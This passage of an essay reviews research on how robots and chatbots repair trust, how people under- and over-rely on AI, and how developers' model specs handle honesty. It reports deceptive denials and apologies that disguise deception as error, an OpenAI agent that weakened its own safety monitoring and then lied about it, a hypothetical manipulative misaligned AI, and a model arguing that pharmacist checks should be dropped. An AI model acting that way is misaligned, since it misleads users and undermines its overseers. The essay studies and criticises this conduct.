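Sebo and colleagues tested the idea with a small robot called Echo, which played ten rounds of a shooting game against each of 82 people. Before the third round, Echo promised not to use a power-up that would freeze the player's spaceship, but then used it. Echo either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, which made the broken promise look like a competence failure, or celebrated, which made it look like an integrity failure. After the round, it either apologised or denied having pressed the button. In the next round, the player had a chance to freeze Echo.

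| Echo's reaction | Echo's reply after the round | Players who froze Echo at the first chance |
|---|---|---|
| "I hit the wrong button" | Apology | 14% |
| "I hit the wrong button" | Denial | 29% |
| Celebration | Apology | 30% |
| Celebration | Denial | 60% |

With about 20 people in each group, only the last row clearly differs from the others. Players' trust ratings after the game partly match the study of accountants. Players who heard about the wrong button trusted Echo more if it apologised, 3.5 out of 7 against 2.7. Those who heard it celebrate gave slightly higher ratings if it denied everything, but that difference could be due to chance.

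The players' behavior fits less well, since the denial provoked the most retaliation in the situation where it should have worked best. But the hiring managers had only heard an accusation, whereas Echo's opponents had just seen the act themselves.

### After the third mistake

A system that makes one mistake will probably make more. *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) is a study of repeated mistakes by a simulated warehouse robot, with 240 participants. The robot handed over boxes, and the participant checked each serial number against the one on a display. Participants lost time and points when the robot handed them a wrong box. After three wrong boxes, neither apologies, explanations, promises nor denials had fully restored people's opinion of the robot's ability or integrity. Denials did worst, and the other three did about equally well.

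Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness only once, so the experiment can't show when the replies stopped working. A related experiment, *Having The Right Attitude* (2022), measured trust after each mistake. According to Esterwood's summary, the replies made a significant difference only after the second mistake. Perhaps people excuse the first mistake whatever the robot says and have stopped listening by the third, but the experiment didn't test this.

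Such replies seem to have little effect overall. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that Esterwood and Robert combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compared each of the robots' repair strategies with no repair. Apologies and explanations did best, but Esterwood called the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

Esterwood concludes that researchers need a different approach. One reason to look for one is that people may give up on a robot that has since improved, but the warehouse robot had not. It got three boxes wrong during a ten-box task, so participants who still doubted it at the end had judged it correctly.

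### A denial that worked

The warehouse result suggests that denial is simply a bad strategy, but Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, found a use for it. Their participants worked in a simulated hospital, counting medicines while robots delivered them. For each of 60 deliveries, a participant could send the robot alone or steer it by remote control. Robots that went alone failed a quarter of the time. An administrator then reported the failure, and the robot gave one of four messages:

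- A short explanation named a cause, such as mixed-up room numbers.
- A long explanation also described a remedy, such as a staff member cleaning a smudged camera.
- An apology came with a promise that the mistake wouldn't happen again.
- A denial blamed something else, such as nobody being there to take the delivery.

The researchers treated each participant as having either high or low trust at any moment, and used the participants' choices to estimate how often each message moved them from one state to the other.

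| After the delivery | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Success, no message | 100% | 21% |

Denial was the best message for keeping trust but didn't help rebuild it. The long explanation was the best message for rebuilding trust, though a successful delivery rebuilt it twice as often. These are rough estimates from 16 people. The robot gave a message after every failure, so the experiment can't show that any message was better than silence.

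Other results on denial are just as mixed. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that denials, promises and justifications all worked. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that denials made people more uncomfortable than apologies or compensation did, whether the failure was one of competence or integrity.

Part of the reason may be what people could see for themselves. In the warehouse, participants saw the wrong serial number. In the hospital, they were busy counting and heard about the failure second-hand, so they couldn't rule out that nobody had been there to take the medicine. This would also explain why players punished Echo for its denials. It can't be the whole explanation, because the studies used different robots and tasks, and some measured trust while others measured discomfort or behaviour. But if it is even partly right, chatbot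 users are poorly placed to resist a denial, because they can seldom see how a model went wrong.

### Explaining a refusal as it happens

Sometimes a system looks untrustworthy when it has done nothing wrong. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire and stayed away for 30 seconds. Half the players got the message "I'm busy", while the others learned that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout.

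| Message | Before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Explanation | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but trust then recovered almost completely. Webb and colleagues suggest that people's immediate reaction to a refusal may be separate from their later judgement.

This is the best kind of trust repair. In both groups the robot really was helping someone. The players who got no explanation distrusted it because they didn't know this, and the explanation told the other group. But players didn't know about the evacuation, so a false excuse in the same words would presumably have worked just as well. Some of the difference may also be due to manners, since "I'm busy" is rather rude. On a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, trust fell by about 6 points in both groups.

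*Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) found that explaining an error repaired every aspect of perceived trustworthiness, but explaining a deliberate choice repaired only perceived ability, not benevolence or integrity. In the firefighting game, by contrast, ratings of the robot's integrity rose after the explanation. Rescuing somebody is an unusually good reason for a refusal, though, and an ordinary reason may achieve less.

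### When the less honest reply works better

Echo's most successful reply was a lie. The researchers had programmed it to freeze the player in every game, so it had not pressed a wrong button. Echo presented a planned act as a mistake and got the milder treatment people give to incompetence.

Players who heard Echo celebrate and then apologise for breaking its promise agreed strongly that it had lied to them, with a score of 6.5 out of 7. Those who heard it celebrate and then deny the whole thing agreed less strongly, at 5.1, although they had been told one more falsehood. Admitting the broken promise seems to have drawn attention to it.

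In *Lying About Lying*, Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) studied apologies for deception. Participants in a simulated drive were rushing a friend to hospital when a robotic assistant falsely told them it had detected police ahead and advised them to keep their speed down. When they asked why it had given them false information, some got only "I'm sorry". Others got an apology that admitted the deception, in some cases with an appeal for forgiveness or an explanation that the robot had feared reckless driving. None of the replies fully restored trust, but the bare apology, which did not admit the deception, restored the most. Among the replies that did admit it, the one with the explanation restored the most.

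The likely reason is that people assume a machine that says something false has made an error. They can keep that assumption after hearing "I'm sorry", but not after hearing "I'm sorry that I deceived you". Although the bare apology contains no false statement, it works by letting people mistake an integrity failure for a competence failure, much as Echo's wrong button did. A system that chose it for that reason would be manipulating the user on most of the accounts described earlier.

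Chatbots can lead people to make the same mistake. ChatGPT apologized to Schwartz for earlier confusion, which made the problem with Varghese sound like a mix-up. More capable systems also make false denials. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied it, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

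One practical argument for honesty is that denials are sometimes exposed. Sebo and colleagues cite the finding by Kim, Ferrin and colleagues that people who deny an integrity failure and are later found out end up less trusted than if they had apologised. This argument applies only where exposure is likely, and a user who never learns that an answer was wrong will never catch the denial either. Mangalindan and colleagues give a better reason. They reject their own most effective message when it is untrue because it conceals the truth from the person who has to decide whether to rely on the robot.

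### Why regained trust is the wrong measure

The delivery experiment shows what that concealment can cost. Participants earned 50 points when the robot succeeded alone and lost 100 when it failed. They earned 30 points for steering it themselves. Since the robot succeeded 75 percent of the time, sending it alone earned an average of

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points.

Steering was therefore worth more than twice as much. The robot would have needed to succeed about 87 percent of the time for trusting it to make sense. Steering took more effort, which the points didn't count, but low trust was right for maximising the score, as participants had been told to do. The denial, which kept trust highest, therefore did the most to keep people relying on the robot and losing points.

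A good repair would restore only as much trust as the system deserves. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the model gets 90 percent of questions like hers right, and a 40 percent chance that it gets only 60 percent right. The weaker model makes four times as many mistakes, so one mistake should cut her odds of having the better model to a quarter of what they were, lowering her estimate from 60 percent to about 27 percent. If both models always apologise, the apology should not change that estimate. Four right answers in a row, if she can check them, would raise it to about 65 percent.

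A true explanation can also change what she should think. If the model went wrong because she had misspelled the name of a medicine, the mistake is weaker evidence about its other answers, and her trust should recover at once. But if the model went wrong because it never looks at the leaflets, she should trust it even less than before. An honest explanation will sometimes reduce trust, and would then count as a failure in an experiment that scores replies by how much trust they restore.

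Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust suggests a better experiment. Researchers could have some systems improve after a mistake and others stay the same, and have both kinds reply to the user. A good form of reply would restore much more trust in the systems that had improved than in those that had not. No robot improved in the warehouse and hospital experiments, so the robots had done nothing to earn any trust their replies won back. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), Esterwood advises that a robot should be sure it has mastered a new task before it tries to repair trust, because it may otherwise lose people's trust for good. The advice is equally sound as a way to protect people from trusting a robot that has not improved.

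### What a chatbot's apology is worth

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between apologies that a chatbot might give to a fictional user called Alice for three errors: suggesting nursing or teaching to her because she was a woman, giving her the wrong time for a booking, and inventing a journal article. A rote apology said only "I'm sorry", an explanatory one gave a cause, and an empathic one acknowledged the harm. Each came with the same correction.

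People preferred explanatory apologies overall, and clearly preferred them for the booking. They preferred empathic apologies for the biased career advice, where the explanation was that the training data contained stereotypes, which some people took as an excuse. They had no clear preference for the invented article. In about half the cases where people chose an explanatory apology, they said they valued the explanation itself.

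These are preferences, and a person may like an apology without trusting the chatbot more, or trust it more without good reason. Every correction in the experiment was right, so the results can't show which apology would help someone catch a second mistake. In one example, Alice found out that the chatbot had invented an article, got an apology and another reference, and thanked the chatbot. The most useful part of the explanatory version was the statement that the chatbot writes from patterns in its training data "without real-time verification". If that is true, she should check the new reference too.

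Even that depends on the explanation being true. A model's account of why it made an error can be as unfaithful as its account of how it reached an answer. When a booking is off by an hour, "I didn't account for the time zone" may be what happened, or it may only be the explanation people usually give for that kind of error.

A model may not be able to apologise at all. Ashktorab and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists twelve features of a full moral apology, including setting out the facts, accepting responsibility, committing to reform, and feeling sorrow or guilt. A recorded apology to callers on hold has almost none of these features. A chatbot's apology looks better because it can mention the details of the case, but a system without beliefs and intentions arguably can't mean it. Ashktorab and colleagues avoid this problem by studying what they call "quasi-apologies",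 words that would be an apology if a person sincerely said them.

The features a model can supply are the ones the woman can use. It can identify exactly which claim was wrong and which of its other answers depended on that claim. If it also told her that she could take both medicines at breakfast, she needs to know that this advice is withdrawn. An expression of deep regret gives her nothing to act on, and it may suggest that the model will take more care next time because it feels bad. Expressing regret may not help the model's reputation either. In one of Esterwood's experiments, apologies, denials and promises made a human-like robot seem to have less integrity than a machine-like robot that gave the same replies.

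### Promises from a system that may forget

"I'll check both leaflets from now on" is a claim about the future, and the model often has no way to make it true. It may hold for the rest of the conversation, because the model still has the woman's complaint in front of it. What happens next week depends on how the system works:

- If the model keeps nothing between conversations, the promise lapses when she closes the chat.
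- If the system saves notes about her, it can store an instruction to check both leaflets. This may help her, provided the model follows the note, but it does nothing for other users.
- If the developer retrains the model, or makes it open both leaflets before it answers, the change can help everyone. The model in the conversation usually can't bring this about, and may not know whether it will happen.

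In the study of chatbot apologies, about 10 percent of the comments on the wrong booking time and 14 percent of those on the invented article expressed a belief that the AI could learn or improve. One participant thought that a single clear example should be enough to stop it repeating the mistake. A promise to improve from a model without memory exploits this belief, even if no one intended it to.

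People also seem to take promises to machines seriously. Twenty of Echo's opponents said they had promised not to freeze it in return. Eighteen of them never did, even though Echo had broken its own promise, while about half of the other players never froze it. The 20 may just have been unusually trusting people, as Sebo and colleagues point out.

A system can lose more trust by breaking a promise than by not making one. Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023) found in *Robot Broken Promise?* that people trusted a robot less if it made a promise and broke it than if it gave a general apology. This depends on people noticing the broken promise. They will notice when a robot repeats a visible mistake, but the woman may never find out that the model has again looked at only one leaflet.

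If a promise is backed by a real change, the system can describe that change. "The system now opens both leaflets before answering questions like yours, and links them" reports something already done, and she can check for the links. A developer could add error rates from the same test before and after the change to show whether it worked. If nothing has changed, the honest reply is that the model can correct this answer but can't guarantee the next one.

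The developer is in a much better position than the model to make promises, because it keeps records, it can change the system, and customers can hold it to what it said. It can also offer compensation, which *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found was the most effective way for a robot to repair trust. Compensation can win undeserved trust too, since a company could pay for occasional mistakes without improving the system. But unlike a free apology, having to pay every time its model was wrong about combining medicines would give a company a reason to reduce those errors.

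## The cost of too little trust, and the case for correcting it

Suppose the model correctly tells the woman that she can take her two medicines together, but she doubts it and skips the new one until her next appointment in three weeks. She may stay ill longer than necessary, and nobody will record this as a failure of AI. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to underuse, although it can do as much harm as overreliance.

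The case for letting a system try to correct her distrust rests on four premises:

1. Some distrust of AI systems is mistaken and costly.
2. The system is sometimes well placed to correct it.
3. It can do so by honest means.
4. As a general practice, using those means does more good than harm.

The argument needs all four. A user's mistake wouldn't justify lying to her, and even if an honest reply helped her, giving replies like it could still be a bad habit if they misled many other people.

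### Whether people trust algorithms too little

The best-known evidence that people can trust algorithms too little is older than today's language models. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 people, who made forecasts such as how well business students would do, based on their applications. A statistical formula made the same forecasts. Depending on their group, participants first saw how the formula had performed, how a person had performed, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the formula's next forecasts or a person's.

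The formula made better predictions than people in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the formula's when they forecast students' success, and almost twice as large when they ranked American states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the formula perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it beat a person, although in one of the four studies that tested this, the difference could have been due to chance. Seeing the formula's mistakes lowered participants' confidence in it, while seeing a person's larger mistakes mostly left their confidence in the person unchanged.

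In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) seem at first to have found the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same estimate, and let them guess again. People moved 45 percent of the way towards the estimate if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 percent if they thought it came from other people. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task, 88 percent of participants preferred the algorithm's forecast to another participant's, and 66 percent preferred it to their own.

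The two results are compatible, because the people in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not seen the algorithm make any mistakes. Many people seem to start out trusting an algorithm and then drop it too quickly once it errs, even if the alternative errs more. Experts were an exception. Seventy American national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than lay people's.

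Later reviews suggest that people's trust in AI varies with the situation. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results and found a mild average aversion to AI, of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which depended strongly on context and was changing fast. A review of 163 studies, described by MIT Sloan, concludes that people consider how capable the AI is and whether the task calls for personal treatment. A system that assumed all its users were too sceptical would often be wrong.

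### Underuse without distrust

People can also underuse a system they think well of. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's predictions. Judged against a panel of five specialists, the system was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, and in a survey only 16 percent called it inaccurate. Its predictions moved the radiologists' assessments toward the system's but didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when they showed high confidence that a disease was absent, and reduced it when they were uncertain.

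The researchers compared these assessments with those implied by Bayes' rule and found two errors. Radiologists gave the system's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. They also treated it as independent of their own evidence, although both came from the same X-ray. If a radiologist suspects disease because of a faint shadow, and the system's prediction reflects the same shadow, treating that prediction as independent evidence means counting the shadow twice.

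A radiologist who only gave the system too little weight would still adjust her assessment in the right direction, but by too little. One who counts evidence twice can adjust it in the wrong direction, and urging her to trust the system more could make this worse. She needs to understand how much its evidence overlaps with hers. Even that may not be enough, since the researchers had told everyone that the system used only the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, it is usually best for either the radiologist or the system to handle a case alone.

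Doctors who use language models also often do worse than the model would alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. The trial didn't measure why the doctors gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions, or they may have asked the model poor questions, which wouldn't be a sign of distrust.

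A 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, *From Tool to Teammate*, had better results. The clinician and the model assessed the case independently, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Clinicians scored 85 percent when the model gave its opinion first and 82 percent when it went second, compared with 75 percent when they used traditional resources. The model alone scored 90 percent, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who worked with it.

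People who know less about a subject probably lose the most by ignoring a good model. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), a study of stroke care, less experienced, non-specialist doctors went from making 60 percent of treatment decisions correctly to 85 percent with a model's help.

### Reasonable caution

Rejecting a correct answer is underuse, but it isn't always bad judgement. The people in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies had seen a record that favoured the formula, whereas the woman with the two medicines has no such record. If her pharmacy opens in an hour, she loses almost nothing by waiting to ask. She may also know something that the model hasn't been told, such as that she has had kidney trouble. The radiologists' assessments improved when they saw patients' clinical histories, which the AI system was never given.

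Experts often gain little from a model's help, so they may lose little by ignoring it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that lists of possible diagnoses from a model helped less experienced doctors but had no detectable benefit for specialists. The benefit shrank markedly when the model's output was biased. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), however, reports signs that doctors relied too much on a model that made suggestions while they were still talking to the patient.

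A single decision rarely shows whether someone is being careful or stubborn, but a series of decisions can. Suppose a doctor overrules a system 100 times, preventing 20 errors but causing 50. She would have done better to overrule it less often, even if each decision seemed sensible when she made it.

Some people also avoid AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, such as privacy or a wish to keep up their own skills. Proof that a model is accurate doesn't refute these reasons, and the model shouldn't treat them as errors.

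### What the system can contribute

The system's main advantage is that it is available when the doubt arises. A pharmacist may be a better source, but the woman has to find one. The model can answer her particular objection at once, point her to the relevant part of the leaflet, and identify what information about her it lacks. But it is poorly suited to settling doubts about its own motives, or to defending an answer when it can't distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

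*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found that the format of a model's advice made a large difference to physicians' accuracy on radiology cases. Neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses was clearly better than no advice.

Earlier sections described honest ways to correct too little trust, such as links to sources and accuracy figures for the right kind of question. Others require no claims about accuracy. *Do people like algorithms?* reports that a brief account of the data an algorithm uses changed many people's preference between the algorithm and a human, though at least a third seemed to have a fixed preference. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A model could similarly let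 the woman change an assumption, such as the dose, and see whether the answer changes.

But these methods could also make people use a bad algorithm more, and even accurate information can increase reliance in the wrong places. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system. The system combined an assessment of the car's photographs with an assessment of its specifications, and some participants saw both. Those participants followed the advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the system was right 75 percent of the time in either case. Seeing the assessments disagree made no difference to their decisions.

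The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was not evidence of the system's reliability. With an ordinary system it might well be, so the participants' inference wasn't foolish. They saw nothing false, yet they relied on the system more without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

### Counting the mistakes

Whether a kind of reply does more good than harm depends on how it affects everyone who receives it. Suppose users working alone get 30 of every 100 questions wrong. If they follow the AI system, they get 10 wrong in areas where it is strong and 45 wrong in areas where it is weak.

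Let *s* be the share of questions in strong areas. A user who follows the system everywhere will make, per 100 questions,

10*s* + 45(1 − *s*) = 45 − 35*s* errors.

This is less than 30 only if *s* is greater than 15/35, or about 43 percent. A user who follows the system only in strong areas makes 30 − 20*s* errors, which is fewer than 30 whenever the system has any strong areas.

| Questions in strong areas | Errors if the user works alone | Errors if the user follows the system everywhere | Errors if the user follows it only in strong areas |
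|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 38 | 26 |
| 40% | 30 | 31 | 22 |
| 60% | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| 80% | 30 | 17 | 14 |

A message that raises reliance everywhere, such as "you can trust me", therefore helps only if strong areas make up more than about 43 percent of the questions. This threshold stays the same even if the message has little effect. If it makes people follow the system on only one more question in ten, equally in strong and weak areas, the gains and losses are both a tenth as large. A message that raises reliance only in strong areas always reduces errors.

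No real system can target its messages perfectly. If 30 percent of the questions are in strong areas, following the system there prevents 6 errors per 100 questions, while following it in weak areas adds 10.5. To reduce errors overall, a message that encourages people to rely on the system must appear on a share of strong questions more than 1.75 times its share of weak ones (10.5 / 6). If it appeared on 70 percent of the strong questions and 30 percent of the weak ones, it would prevent about one error per 100 questions.

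Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose the system is strong on vitamins and weak on combining prescription medicines, and an error in a weak area does three times as much harm as one in a strong area. General reassurance then helps only if more than 69 percent of questions are in strong areas. If an error in a weak area does ten times as much harm, the threshold is 88 percent. If the strong areas are the dangerous ones, the threshold is below 43 percent, and staying silent does more harm.

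Even a message that appears only in the system's strong areas can do more harm than good if some errors are worse than others. Following the system there reduces errors from 30 to 10 per 100 questions, but the user might have got some of those 10 questions right alone. In the worst case, all 10 errors are new. Following the system would still be better unless each new error did more than three times as much harm as each of the 30 it avoided.

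### An assistant that also raises doubts

In principle, an assistant could encourage people who trust it too little and caution those who trust it too much. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested this idea. Each participant worked through 30 problems. Some answered school science questions, and others, all doctors, made diagnoses from lists of symptoms. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the assistant's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

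Doctors' trust affected which diagnoses they accepted. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 percent of the correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40 percent at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 8 percent when it was lower.

The adaptive assistant added a few sentences supporting its answer when trust was below 5. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. The supporting explanations reduced underuse at low trust by 13 to 31 percent, and the reasons for doubt reduced overreliance at high trust by 10 to 23 percent. Showing explanations all the time was less useful, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

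Most of these experiments used a simulated assistant, but one used a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 60 people answering science questions. The table covers cases where the person's trust was low or high.

| | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Final decisions that were right | 58% | 68% |

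Srinivasan and Thomason also tried a small deception. When trust was low, they showed participants the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, although the assistant wasn't doing any extra reasoning. The message didn't reduce underuse. When trust was high, making participants wait ten seconds before deciding did reduce overreliance.

A weakness of the method is that it responds to how much a person trusts the assistant, not to how much trust the assistant deserves. The simulated assistant was right on 64 to 71 percent of the problems, and its supporting explanations defended its answer even when it was wrong. The method worked well enough overall, but it would have given the same kind of encouragement to a doctor with good reason to distrust a worse assistant. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the assistant is much more accurate than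 the user.

Choosing reasons according to how much a person trusts the assistant is also selective, like the true accuracy figure quoted in reply C. A doubter sees only the case for an answer, though she might particularly want the case against it. The assistant could avoid this by giving both cases to anyone who asks. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the assistant is estimating their trust, and warn against using such estimates to manipulate people.

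Ordinary assistants would also have to guess how much people trust them. The researchers tried several ways of estimating trust from the interaction history, and none was good at detecting very low or very high trust. Participants also learned the correct answer after every problem, an advantage users seldom have.

### The interest in being trusted

A developer usually earns more when people use its system more. That incentive is a good reason to discount the system's assurances, but it doesn't make a leaflet any less accurate.

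The developer's interest can still affect when the system presents evidence of its reliability. It might do so whenever a user doubts it but say nothing when a user trusts it too much. Even if every reply were true, the system would then only ever encourage more reliance. To be fair, it would have to correct undeserved trust as readily as undeserved doubt. Outsiders could check this by giving the system questions with known answers and counting how often it encourages or discourages reliance when it is right and when it is wrong.

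Developers don't always gain from more trust. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company whose assistant advises doctors may worry more about overreliance than about too little trust, because overreliance could leave it liable. It might prefer to attach warnings to everything, even if patients lost the benefit of good advice.

### One habit of speech, many users

An overly reassuring pharmacist misleads only her own customers, and another pharmacist may catch her mistakes. A model has the same tendencies in every conversation. If ten million people read a phrase that leads one in a thousand of them to accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have rejected, it will mislead ten thousand people. Asking a friend for a second opinion may not help, because the friend may have asked the same model.

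This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't favour silence in particular, because a habit of giving way or of expressing needless doubt reaches just as many people. Scale also makes it easier to measure a reply's effects. A developer can show randomly chosen users different versions of a reply, on questions with known answers, and see which version helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. This test would miss slower effects, such as people losing the ability to check answers themselves, so it can't permanently justify a way of replying.

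### A system with hidden aims

A misaligned system, one whose aims differ from what its developers or users intend, would also present good evidence and correct people's unfounded doubts, because this would earn trust that it could use later. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI system has long given excellent advice. The system then falsely tells the politician that a trusted adviser is disloyal. Other sources seem to confirm this, but they all trace back to the same AI. When the politician asks for evidence against the claim, the system offers only the weakest counterarguments.

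The scenario is speculative and, by design, assumes that nobody has taken precautions. But it shows a real limit on what a good record can prove, since a patient deceiver could match an honest system's record until the day it deceives.

Despite this objection, the case for correcting distrust holds when users can check the evidence without relying on the system. For example, a manufacturer's leaflet reads the same whatever the model's motives are. The case fails when the system controls all the evidence or chooses which parts people see. In the politician's situation, a better argument from the system shouldn't count for much.

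### Evidence from someone else

Someone could accept all this and still argue that the system should leave its defence to others. Laboratories can test it, pharmacists can check its answers, and neither has the same stake in the result as the system. The post about misaligned systems likewise proposes that outside researchers test whether models tell the truth and publicise any lies they find.

Outside evidence is usually better, but it often arrives late or is too general. A laboratory can report how often a model is right about combining medicines, but not whether the woman has misread a particular line of the leaflet. Even good evidence doesn't always change behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists information about the system's accuracy and fifty example cases, but the radiologists still gave its predictions too little weight.

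It therefore makes sense for outsiders to produce the evidence about a system's reliability and for the system to link to all of it. That would leave less room for choosing the most flattering test, as in reply C.

### When the doubter is an overseer

An overseer is a person or organisation that decides what a system may do and how closely to watch it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft prescriptions, and a pharmacist must approve each one. After 500 drafts without a serious mistake, the model writes that the approvals now only delay treatment.

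The model may be right, but 500 good drafts are weaker evidence than they seem. A system that made a serious mistake in 6 of every 1,000 drafts would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 500 without one. In a hospital that writes 100,000 prescriptions a year, that rate would mean 600 serious mistakes. The 500 drafts were also all written while a pharmacist was checking, so they don't show what the system would do if nobody was.

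The woman's doubt concerns one answer, and if she is wrong to drop it, a pharmacist may still catch the mistake. The hospital keeps that pharmacist in place because it doubts the system. If it is wrong to drop that doubt, it loses both a safeguard against mistakes and its best way of discovering them. Its distrust can therefore be worth keeping even if the system turns out to be reliable, much as insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down.

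The hospital should base its decision on evidence that the model can't select or alter. It could slip drafts with known errors into the pharmacist's queue to see how many she catches. It could also stop requiring approval for a few low-risk medicines while someone audits a random sample. In both cases, it could keep records that the model can't edit, which matters because AI systems have already interfered with their own supervision. OpenAI, for example, reported that an agent weakened its safety monitoring and then denied it.

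Checks have drawbacks too, and if a model notices that patients are waiting six hours for approval, it should report the delay. The hospital can confirm this from its own records and decide what to do. But the model shouldn't argue that it can safely be left unsupervised, or adapt its arguments to how much the pharmacist seems to trust it. That kind of adaptation might correct a mistake the woman has made about her medicines, but using it on the pharmacist would teach the system how to get its checks removed.

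## What developers' rules and the law allow

A hospital can set its own terms for a model that drafts prescriptions, but the woman at home asking about her two medicines has to rely on rules that other people wrote. Some of these rules are laws, and others are in documents, often called model specs, in which developers describe how they want their models to behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, although little independent guidance exists for writing them. Anthropic and OpenAI both cover honesty, persuasion and trust in theirs.

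### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic calls its document a constitution and uses it to train its model, Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, whose listed authors include several Claude models, set out four rules that matter when a user doubts an answer:

- Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence and its reasoning.
- It should practically never lie or deceive. This rules out white lies, and also true statements that Claude selects or frames to give a false impression.
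- It should not manipulate people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or getting round their reason. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant.
- It should protect people's ability to think for themselves, partly because a model that talks to so many people could push them all towards its own views.

Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should suspect that something has gone wrong if it is influencing a person in ways it would be uncomfortable revealing.

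Claude may still defend an answer under these rules. Askell and colleagues want it to disagree with experts when it has good reason, and to tell people things they may not want to hear. Claude would also break the rules if it dropped a correct answer because the woman wrote "That can't be right."

The constitution also sets a standard for trust. Askell and colleagues think people can reasonably rely on an AI system, as they do on doctors and encyclopedias they can't check, if the system is reliable and their trust is "suitably sensitive" to that reliability. This is close to what Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust, and it requires more than honesty. Claude could tell the woman only the truth and still leave her trusting it as much about combining medicines, where it might be weak, as about vitamins, where it might be strong.

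This standard concerns how trust varies over many answers, so no single reply can meet or break it. Claude can't tell from one conversation whether its way of answering doubters makes people's trust more or less sensitive, but Anthropic could measure this across many conversations.

### OpenAI's change of mind about changing minds

OpenAI's Model Spec started out much more restrictive. The company published the first draft in May 2024 with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that one of the draft's defaults was "Don't try to change anyone's mind". The model was supposed to inform people without influencing them. In OpenAI's example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the preferred reply states the scientific consensus once, then leaves the user to believe what they like.

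Informing someone often influences them, which is a problem for this rule. The leaflet in reply A, for example, informed the woman and changed her mind. A model could obey the rule by giving her the leaflet and saying nothing more, an approach that would at least have spared the consultants GPT-4's escalating defences. But if she then misread a line, the model would have to choose between correcting her and not influencing her.

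In February 2025 OpenAI dropped the default. The version announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, whether by manipulating them, hiding relevant facts or stressing only some viewpoints. So the model may now change someone's mind, provided it uses fair means and has no aim of its own. This rule is better but harder to apply, because an observer who sees a model trying to persuade someone can't see whether it has an agenda.

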